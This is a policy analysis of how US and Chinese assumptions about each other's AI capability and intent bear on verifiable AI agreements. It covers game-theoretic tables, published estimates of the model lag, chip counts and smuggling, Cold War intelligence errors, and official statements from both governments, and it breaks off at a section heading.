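# Strategic Assumptions about Rival AI Powers and the Feasibility of Verifiable AI Agreements

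## What an AI agreement between rivals has to solve

An international AI agreement is a commitment by two or more states to follow shared rules on how they build or use artificial intelligence. The rules could cap the size of the systems each side may build, require tests before a release, or ban one kind of system. Governments have reason to hesitate before signing, because a state that holds back while its rival secretly continues loses ground and may be no safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If one country is careful while another builds such systems carelessly, the careful country is still exposed to the danger and has also weakened its own industry.

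In most cases, a government probably would not limit its AI work if it could not see whether its rival was doing the same. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement is unlikely to have much effect on what states do if nobody can detect violations.

The systems at issue are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Developers build them from data, algorithms and compute, which means the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems and the calculations done on those chips. Training first produces a model from data, fine-tuning then adjusts how it behaves, and inference is the use of the model, for example to answer a question or write a program. People who design agreements concentrate on compute because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, whereas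 a state can hardly prove that it has kept no copy of a data set. Baker and colleagues call AI work "large-scale" when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They note that frontier developers were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

Few states can work at that scale. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a contender for the most advanced AI would need control of AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories. It finds the United States and its allies best placed, with China perhaps able to compete. Other countries hold indispensable parts of the supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the world has more than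 two powers, but models a contest between two states because computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated in so few places. Most analysis also focuses on two states, the United States and China. This simplification calls for some caution, since it also makes the mathematics much easier.

### Checking a rival with and without its help

Verification is any process by which one party to an agreement assesses whether another is complying. In unilateral verification, a state checks its rival without the rival's cooperation, for example by satellite or espionage. In cooperative verification, the inspected state helps by declaring its sites, admitting inspectors or installing monitoring equipment. Writers on the subject use two terms from computer security, calling the state showing that it complies the Prover and the party assessing that claim the Verifier. Under a treaty between the United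 States and China, each government would have to fill both roles.

Whether unilateral checking is enough depends on what the treaty restricts. Harack and colleagues point out that the naval agreements of the early twentieth century did without cooperative verification because nobody could hide a battleship under construction. Nuclear arms control also relied on unilateral means until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites.

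An AI data centre is a little like the battleship in that outsiders can estimate its capacity. In *Google Omaha*, an entry in its data centre directory updated in September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has computing capacity equal to about 199,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit) and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Epoch AI bases these figures on satellite images, a model that infers power use from cooling equipment, regulatory filings, and data on which chips were available. The entry lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as "speculative". Even in an open country with public filings, outside analysts can estimate the site's chips but only guess at who runs them.

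Satellite images provide a check on company statements. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis contradicted parts of the companies' announcements. But Epoch AI has acknowledged, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that sites below 100 megawatts may escape notice and could together have significant capacity.

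A sharper camera would not reveal what a data centre's chips are calculating, because the building looks the same whether they are training a new model or serving paying customers. The same hardware can switch between the two from one week to the next. A data centre's size does not reveal its purpose either if developers can split one training run across several sites, as Harack and colleagues assume. Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to knowing its use "a large leap".

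Spies and hackers can sometimes detect violations of an AI agreement. Harack and colleagues doubt that a treaty could depend on them, since they can lose access when the target improves its security, and one side may have access that the other lacks. A government that catches a violation this way may also keep quiet about it, because an accusation could expose the source.

Restraint is also harder to prove than capability, because a state has to show that it has no secret project. For rules about what chips compute, the Verifier therefore needs the Prover's help, which the Prover has reasons to limit. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that states worry a rival will find weaknesses in their military or industrial systems, and that companies worry about competitors. He thinks cryptographic methods could let a Prover show compliance without handing over its data, though a version secure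 enough for state secrets still needs years of work.

### Two ways to rank the same four outcomes

A government that cannot check what its rival is doing has to act partly on fear, and its precautions then frighten the rival. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of this problem, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. British ministers saw the growing German fleet as a threat to their country's survival and saw no matching risk to Germany, tending to overlook the German trade and colonies that the Royal Navy could seize in any quarrel. Similarly, a government that buys chips to avoid being surprised by a rival's AI gives the rival a reason to buy more.

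Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain their frontier AI work or to race, which means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting added risk to avoid falling behind. Much of the argument about AI agreements is over how governments rank the four possible outcomes. In the tables below, which follow Jervis's rankings, the first number is the American rank and the second is the Chinese rank, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

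In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **United States races** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Washington's first choice is to race while China holds back. Its second is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back while China races. Washington therefore does better by racing whatever China does. Beijing ranks the outcomes the same way, with the roles reversed, so both race and get their third choice, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

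In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but races if it expects the other to race:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Jervis calls this game the Stag Hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable in this game, because neither side gains by being the only one to change course.

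The tables differ only in the order of the top two ranks. Restraining alone comes last in both, so a government that expects its rival to cheat will race in either game. Convincing proof that China is restraining makes restraint the better choice for Washington in the trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, Washington would still rather race. An agreement can hold in a prisoner's dilemma only if the two governments expect to keep dealing with each other and can punish cheating, which, as Harack and colleagues note, requires being able to detect it.

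People disagree about which table fits AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, creates a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that such a system could overpower a major military. They reply that a system that strong would give a rival reason to attack before it was finished, and could destroy the state that built it if its makers lost control. An official who thinks loss of control is unlikely and the winner's advantage is enormous will still choose the first table.

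Officials do not always consider every combination of choices. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building after weighing what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built, but he never considered the possibility that neither would.

### From an estimate to an agreement

A government deciding whether to sign first estimates its rival's capability, including how far ahead or behind the rival is and how quickly it could move. It then estimates the rival's intent, where the same facts can support different interpretations. Between the wars, for example, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington appears so far to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. An American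 official who accepts this argument will interpret a new Chinese data centre differently from one who does not.

The two estimates and the government's view of the dangers determine whether its best response is to race, to restrain itself, or to restrain itself only if the rival does. In the last case, it has to decide how much evidence of the rival's restraint it needs, and this limits the form the agreement can take. States can exchange public pledges without inspections, but a limit on the number of chips requires counting them, and a rule about which models those chips may train requires some access to the computation.

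An example with invented numbers shows how much the first estimate can matter. Suppose Washington is considering a mutual cap on the size of training runs. It believes that China is three months behind, and it scores the outcomes this way: 10 for mutual restraint, 8 for racing while China restrains, 4 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. These scores make the situation a trust dilemma. If *p* is the probability that China keeps to the cap, restraint is worth 10*p* to Washington and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If American analysts, relying on satellite images and Chinese statements, put *p* at 40 per cent, Washington will refuse the cap unless China accepts monitoring that raises *p* above two-thirds.

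Now suppose new intelligence indicates that China is eighteen months behind. A year of undetected cheating would still leave the United States in front, so restraining alone scores 3 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which beats racing once *p* is above one-third, so the analysts' 40 per cent is now enough. Washington could accept a cap verified by declarations and satellites, without inspectors in data centres. Jervis finds similar reasoning in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive even a Soviet lead, while advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

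A wide lead can also work against an agreement. With an eighteen-month lead, Washington might think it would almost certainly win if it raced while China held back, and raise its score for that outcome from 8 to 9.5. The threshold then returns to two-thirds. If the score rises above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no evidence of Chinese restraint would make the cap worth keeping. Beijing has its own scores, and may see the cap as a way to keep it eighteen months behind permanently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, under some conditions the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it.

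Monitoring can change these scores as well as the probability. A Verifier that finds cheating within weeks shortens the time its own state is the only one showing restraint, which makes that outcome less harmful. For much the same reason, Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its part before risking more. On that logic, a government that would refuse a permanent cap might accept a renewable six-month one.

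## Estimating a rival's AI capability

In the invented example above, Washington changed its answer to a proposed cap when its estimate of the Chinese lag rose from three months to eighteen. Published estimates in the autumn of 2026 were closer together but still differed. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave a possible lag of up to nine months. Both figures could be correct, since a few points on a test can take months to gain.

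A government can make its own estimate of a rival's AI capability by testing the models the rival has released. It can also count the rival's chips, look at its data centres and power supply, study its researchers, and spy on its unreleased models. Nearly all the published figures come from model tests.

### What tests of released models show

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the numbers set in training) and run the models, so a foreign government can test them on its own machines. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, does this regularly.

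CAISI assigns each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, so that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It chooses the values that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reports capability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

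CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the leading model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI estimated the lag by finding an earlier American model at V4 Pro's level, GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

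DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. In CAISI's results for a mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. An easy test makes the two models look nearly equal because both score close to the maximum. Developers can also train their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling a public test, which is harder to do with a private one.

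CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick out the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But CAISI is an American government office, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the office probably has its own political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady.

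Two months later CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model matches an American model from December 2025 in overall capability and one from February 2026 in cyber capability. The release dates imply lags of about six and four months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between two more recent American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

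The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found that the lag depends on the type of task. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. UK AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them, and it warns against extending its cyber results to other abilities. Its internal tests through most of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so on its measure the gap has narrowed.

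Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly ahead of it. The average lag was four months. This standard is generous, because Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scores. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months.

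The estimated lag of Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, depends heavily on that standard. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, which scored 153.5. By the stricter standard, it was therefore at least five months behind when it was released. But the margin of error on its score runs from about 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a model released three days later.

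| Tester | Chinese or open-weight model | Type of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day, January to May 2026 | Many fields | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |

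The most recent cyber figure is at the upper end of this range. An October 2026 entry in *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's research, puts the lag of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months.

Most of the known errors in public tests make the follower look closer than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Other errors make the follower look further behind than it is. People who run private tests often rent an open-weight model from an outside host, and a poor installation can lower its score. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune its set-up to maximise their performance.

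A single good result can mislead. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow China's gap with the US to "weeks". Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026).

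Within a week of Kimi K3's release, British and American testers had found a large weakness in its cyber capabilities. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. An analyst who relied on the general ranking would have badly overestimated Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

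### Why an open-weight lag is not a gap between states

The open-weight lag measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It is a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States because the strongest open-weight models now happen to be Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. But American companies also publish open weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and the Chinese company Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only as an online service.

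If Moonshot kept the weights of its next model private, the open-weight lag could grow even though China had lost no capability. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the lag would fall to zero. Chinese companies could then use that model, but they would be no better at building the next one.

A state's AI capability also depends on how many copies of a model it can run, which tests of a single copy do not measure. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the chips could run ten times as many copies for research or cyber attacks.

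Distillation further complicates the comparison. A developer distils a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. According to The Korea Times, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of extracting capabilities from advanced American models this way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. It is also hard to convert the committee's "much" into a number of months of progress.

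If the accusations are right, tests still correctly measure what a distilled model can do, because it can write an exploit or solve an equation however it learned to. But a small lag today can make its developer look more capable of overtaking a rival than it is, because a laboratory that depends on the rival's answers will slow down if the rival blocks its access. An analyst who judges the model by the laboratory's chips will underestimate it, since copying lets the laboratory build a better model than its own computing power would suggest.

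Distillation may also make a model's abilities uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in cyber tasks. That would fit with the safeguards on the public versions of American models, which block many requests for exploits. A copier would therefore collect fewer useful examples of exploit writing than of ordinary programming.

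The current restrictions may provide some evidence of what happens without distillation. Tom's Hardware describes tighter defences at American companies and attributes the possible nine-month lag to them and to curbs on rented chips. That figure is still mostly a forecast, and even if the lag did grow, it would not show how much each restriction had contributed.

### What a lag in months is worth

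The importance of a lag depends on how fast the leader is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2, a seven-month lag by a factor of about 3.4, and the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro by a factor of 4.

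The calculation requires a measure of capability that can double. The length of the tasks a system can complete would qualify, because a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. Test scores would not, because a score of 80 per cent does not show that a model is twice as capable as one scoring 40, and a model at 60 per cent cannot double its score. The index behind Epoch AI's four-month figure also has no meaningful zero, so its average gap of 8 points cannot be restated as a ratio.

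The calculation also applies one doubling time to every field and assumes that it stays constant. A 7-month lag is a factor of 2 if the doubling time is seven months and a factor of 5 if it is three months, so a government that knows the lag exactly can still be wrong about the size of the lead.

A 4-month lag means that American AI passed China's present level four months ago, not that China will reach today's American level in four months. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that this matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier. The best American model had already reached 60, and how long Z.ai would need to get there depended on how fast it improved.

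If the leader's capability doubles every four months and the follower's every three, the follower gains one-twelfth of a doubling on the leader each month. It therefore needs 12 months to close a 4-month lag and 21 months to close a 7-month one. If both double every four months, the lag in months stays the same, but the absolute gap in capability keeps growing.

### Chips made, smuggled and rented

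A count of a rival's chips, unlike a test of its current models, gives some idea of what it could build next. China gets chips from its own factories, legal imports and smugglers, and it also rents computing time from foreign data centres. Analysts have to make a different kind of guess about each of these sources.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend chips that year. An estimate of factory capacity leaves out parts already in storage. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Allen, 2025) cites sources who said that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies that ended up with Huawei. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so the stock was enough for up to a million chips, before losses in assembly.

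Smuggled chips are even harder to count. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Investigators learn mostly about smugglers who get caught or talk to reporters, so they have to guess at the rest.

These figures are more than a year old and do not cover the same period, but a rough calculation shows how far apart two honest estimates could be. If an Ascend chip does 60 per cent of the work of an H100, an analyst who accepts Kessler's ceiling and the lowest smuggling figure gets the equivalent of 130,000 H100s. An analyst who instead assumes that Huawei turns all its stored dies into chips and that smugglers bring in 300,000 H100s gets 900,000. The lower estimate is less than the computing capacity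 of the single Google site in Nebraska described earlier, and the higher one is more than four times that capacity. Neither estimate includes the chips that Nvidia sold to China legally.

Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies rent chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that American officials tightened the rules on this in 2026. Z.ai reportedly delayed some releases as a result. Counting only the chips on Chinese soil would have underestimated China's capability, but counting rented chips as part of its permanent stock would overestimate it, because a change in American rules can cut off access.

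Estimating capability from any of these counts also means assuming that the owner can use its chips well. Chips can sit idle because the owner lacks power, networking equipment or working software. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its programs from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, and engineers doing that work have less time to improve models. During such a change, a chip count probably overstates what a laboratory can do, even if the count is accurate.

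### Electricity and researchers

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Americans who worry about losing the AI race often mention this. Spare power lets a country build data centres quickly, but they still need chips. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that many claims of a Chinese lead mistake resources for useful capabilities. National electricity output is a clear example, since most of it goes to factories, homes and other uses unrelated to AI.

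The power supply of a particular site is more informative. Epoch AI's figures for the Nebraska site imply about 1.2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. If a Chinese site drew the same 237 megawatts but its chips needed twice as much power for the same work, it would have the capacity of about 100,000 H100s instead of 199,000. An analyst who used the Nebraska ratio would therefore overestimate the Chinese site's capacity by a factor of two. Analysts can also underestimate a rival's total capacity, because satellite surveys can miss small sites.

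Researchers who publish are easier to count than chips. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) used papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022 to identify the top fifth of researchers in the field. About 47 per cent of them had taken their first degree in China, but only 28 per cent worked there, compared with 42 per cent in the United States. Which country appears to be ahead therefore depends on whether researchers are counted by where they studied or where they work.

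Conference papers are also a poor guide to the few hundred people who know how to run a very large training project. American companies now publish little about that work, so a count of papers probably understates American talent. The count is several years old and would miss researchers who have since returned to their home countries. Talent figures are more useful for judging whether a country could sustain a large AI programme over a decade than for estimating how many months behind it is.

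### Models nobody has released

The lags in the table above were measured using only models that the testers could obtain. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which has no score on the index because outsiders have not run it on enough tests. When American companies hold back their best systems, public tests understate the American lead.

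Chinese companies could also be holding back models, in which case public tests would overstate the lead over China. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, finds that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Z.ai has removed its public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and says it will publish future findings through state databases. Such lists help foreign analysts because they show what a model has done outside a test.

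The two governments also do not see the same evidence. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on their own servers for as long as they like. American developers give CAISI versions of their models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. A Chinese analyst with an ordinary account tests a version that blocks some requests, and might therefore underestimate the American lead in cyber capabilities.

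Espionage could provide some of this missing information, but stolen test results would have many of the same problems as published ones. An internal score may come from an unfinished model or from tests chosen to impress the developer's own managers. A copy of the model would be much better evidence, but a government that stole one could also use it, so the theft would change the capability gap that the government was trying to measure.

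Selective release distorts estimates of both the size of a capability gap and how it changes over time. If a Chinese company publishes a model as soon as it is ready while an American one holds its model back for three months of safety work, the measured Chinese lag will be three months too short. If the American company then drops its waiting period, the lag will appear to grow by three months even though neither side's research has changed. Analysts therefore need to know when each model was finished, which companies seldom announce.

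### The missile gap and the first Soviet bomb

American intelligence agencies have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated a rival's technology. The best-known overestimate was of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. The declassified National Intelligence Estimates, which contain the agencies' agreed judgements, record the overestimate that followed.

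In a special estimate of December 1957, US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In August 1958, in National Intelligence Estimate 11-5-58, they judged that it could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. By February 1960 they had reduced the forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 missiles on launchers. In September 1961 they estimated the current force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Soviet Union had only about four operational ICBM launchers at the time, not counting test pads.

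US intelligence agencies had based their forecasts largely on how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if Moscow gave them the highest priority. But the first Soviet ICBM was huge, slow to fuel and expensive to base, so Moscow deployed only a few while it developed a better one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had found little sign of a large force, but they had photographed only part of the country, so the agencies couldn't rule out missiles elsewhere. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, consistently argued for higher estimates than the Army and Navy did.

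Satellite photographs corrected the error. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and within about a year the photographs covered enough of the likely sites to rule out a large force.

By then the supposed gap had influenced American policy. The Eisenhower administration sped up its missile programmes and agreed to place shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour, but the new administration still expanded the missile programme. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The supposed gap was not the only reason for that number, but the correction came too late to stop the build-up.

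American analysts had made the opposite error about the atomic bomb. In 1949 they thought that the Soviet Union could test one by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably would in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA circulated the 1953 date again on 20 September, while other officials were still analysing radioactive dust that an American aircraft had collected. The analysts had overestimated how much a uranium shortage would delay the Soviet programme and had not allowed enough for espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, had given Moscow details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed that design.

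Analysts can make both errors about AI. An analyst who counts China's chips and assumes they will all go into one enormous training run is repeating the reasoning of 1958. Chinese companies may prefer to use most of their chips to serve customers, much as Moscow preferred to wait for a better missile. Assuming that a chip shortage will hold China back for years risks repeating the error of 1949, because distillation and theft can save a follower much of the leader's work.

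Many of today's figures also come from interested parties. DeepSeek and Z.ai want customers to think that their models are nearly as good as American ones. American companies that want tighter export controls have reason to say that the American lead is shrinking, while the officials who designed the controls have reason to say that it is growing. Their figures may still be right, but a government should ask what each source would gain from a larger or smaller gap, as Eisenhower had reason to do with the Air Force.

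Analysts today have an advantage over those of the 1950s, who had no Soviet missiles to test. CAISI can run a Chinese model on thousands of tasks, and the resulting estimates for released models differ by months, whereas the missile forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than ten. But analysts can't resolve a dispute about secret AI models with satellites, as they did for launchers, because a finished model is a file that fits on a few disks.

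Better estimates may also change few minds. Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win. When she asked people there how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

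## Judging whether a rival intends to race

A government that knew exactly how many chips its rival owned would still have to guess what the rival meant to do with them. It would also have to guess how the rival would respond if it slowed its own AI development, which matters more for an agreement. Washington can't tell from China's data centres alone whether Beijing wants to win whatever the risks or would stop if the United States did. Beijing has the same difficulty with Washington.

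### What Washington says

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and reap economic and military benefits. An ecosystem includes customers and software as well as models, so the race is partly for market share. The plan calls for lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and tighter enforcement of chip controls. It also calls for government tests of frontier models and research on how to control AI systems.

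Trump has been blunter. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". According to AP's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he accepted the need for some regulation, without giving details, and said winning would help with the risks. A day later he called the warnings "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Later that month he told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

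He took the same line in a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, his administration's term for AI. He also said in the speech that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

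Trump appears to assume that the first country to win will keep a lasting advantage, and that China would use an American slowdown to get ahead. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an essay in The Conversation by an international relations scholar, disputes the second assumption and argues that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI as well. That is plausible if Chinese developers rely on American models as heavily as Washington alleges. *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the White House accused China in April of stealing from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale", and that Beijing rejected the charge as baseless. A laboratory that depended on copying could catch up with a leader that paused but would struggle to pull ahead, so it is hard to believe both that China's progress is mostly copied and that China would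 overtake the United States if it paused.

### What Beijing says

China's main domestic policy on AI is AI Plus, which its cabinet, the State Council, set out in August 2025. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The policy also calls for better basic models, but its numerical targets are for adoption, and it sets no date for building a system of a given capability.

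President Xi Jinping described Chinese aims more fully at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He called AI a new engine of economic growth and promised to support open-source development. He asked for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and for constant effort to prevent loss of control. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Fortune (2026) mentions that phrase alongside the American-led restrictions that have kept advanced technology from China and pushed it to develop its own.

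China presents itself abroad as the country that will share AI. The July 2025 plan reproduced in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* promises support for computing power and data centres, especially in developing countries. A year later, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xi wants a global framework based on consensus, with an important role for the United Nations. But his speech proposed no limits on chips or training runs and didn't offer inspections, so it gave American officials little idea of what restraint China would accept.

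Specialists also disagree about what Xi means by control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a round table on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She adds that "controllability" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real change of posture, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, but she can't tell whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

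China's response to the slowdown calls is ambiguous. *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. In the Chinese text, which 吴 and 曹 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, the phrase translated as "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading threat narratives of all kinds". An English reader could mistake the translation for a Chinese version of Trump's "hoax". The reporter had asked about both the proposed slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, so Guo may have been dismissing fear of AI or fear of China. Fear of China seems the better guess, given what Xi had said about loss of control two months earlier, but Guo neither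 accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

Other Chinese officials speak more openly about competition. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that weekend that AI had become a new field of rivalry between great powers, according to EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). In the same article, he called for closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure and military uses.

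### The suspicion that safety talk serves containment
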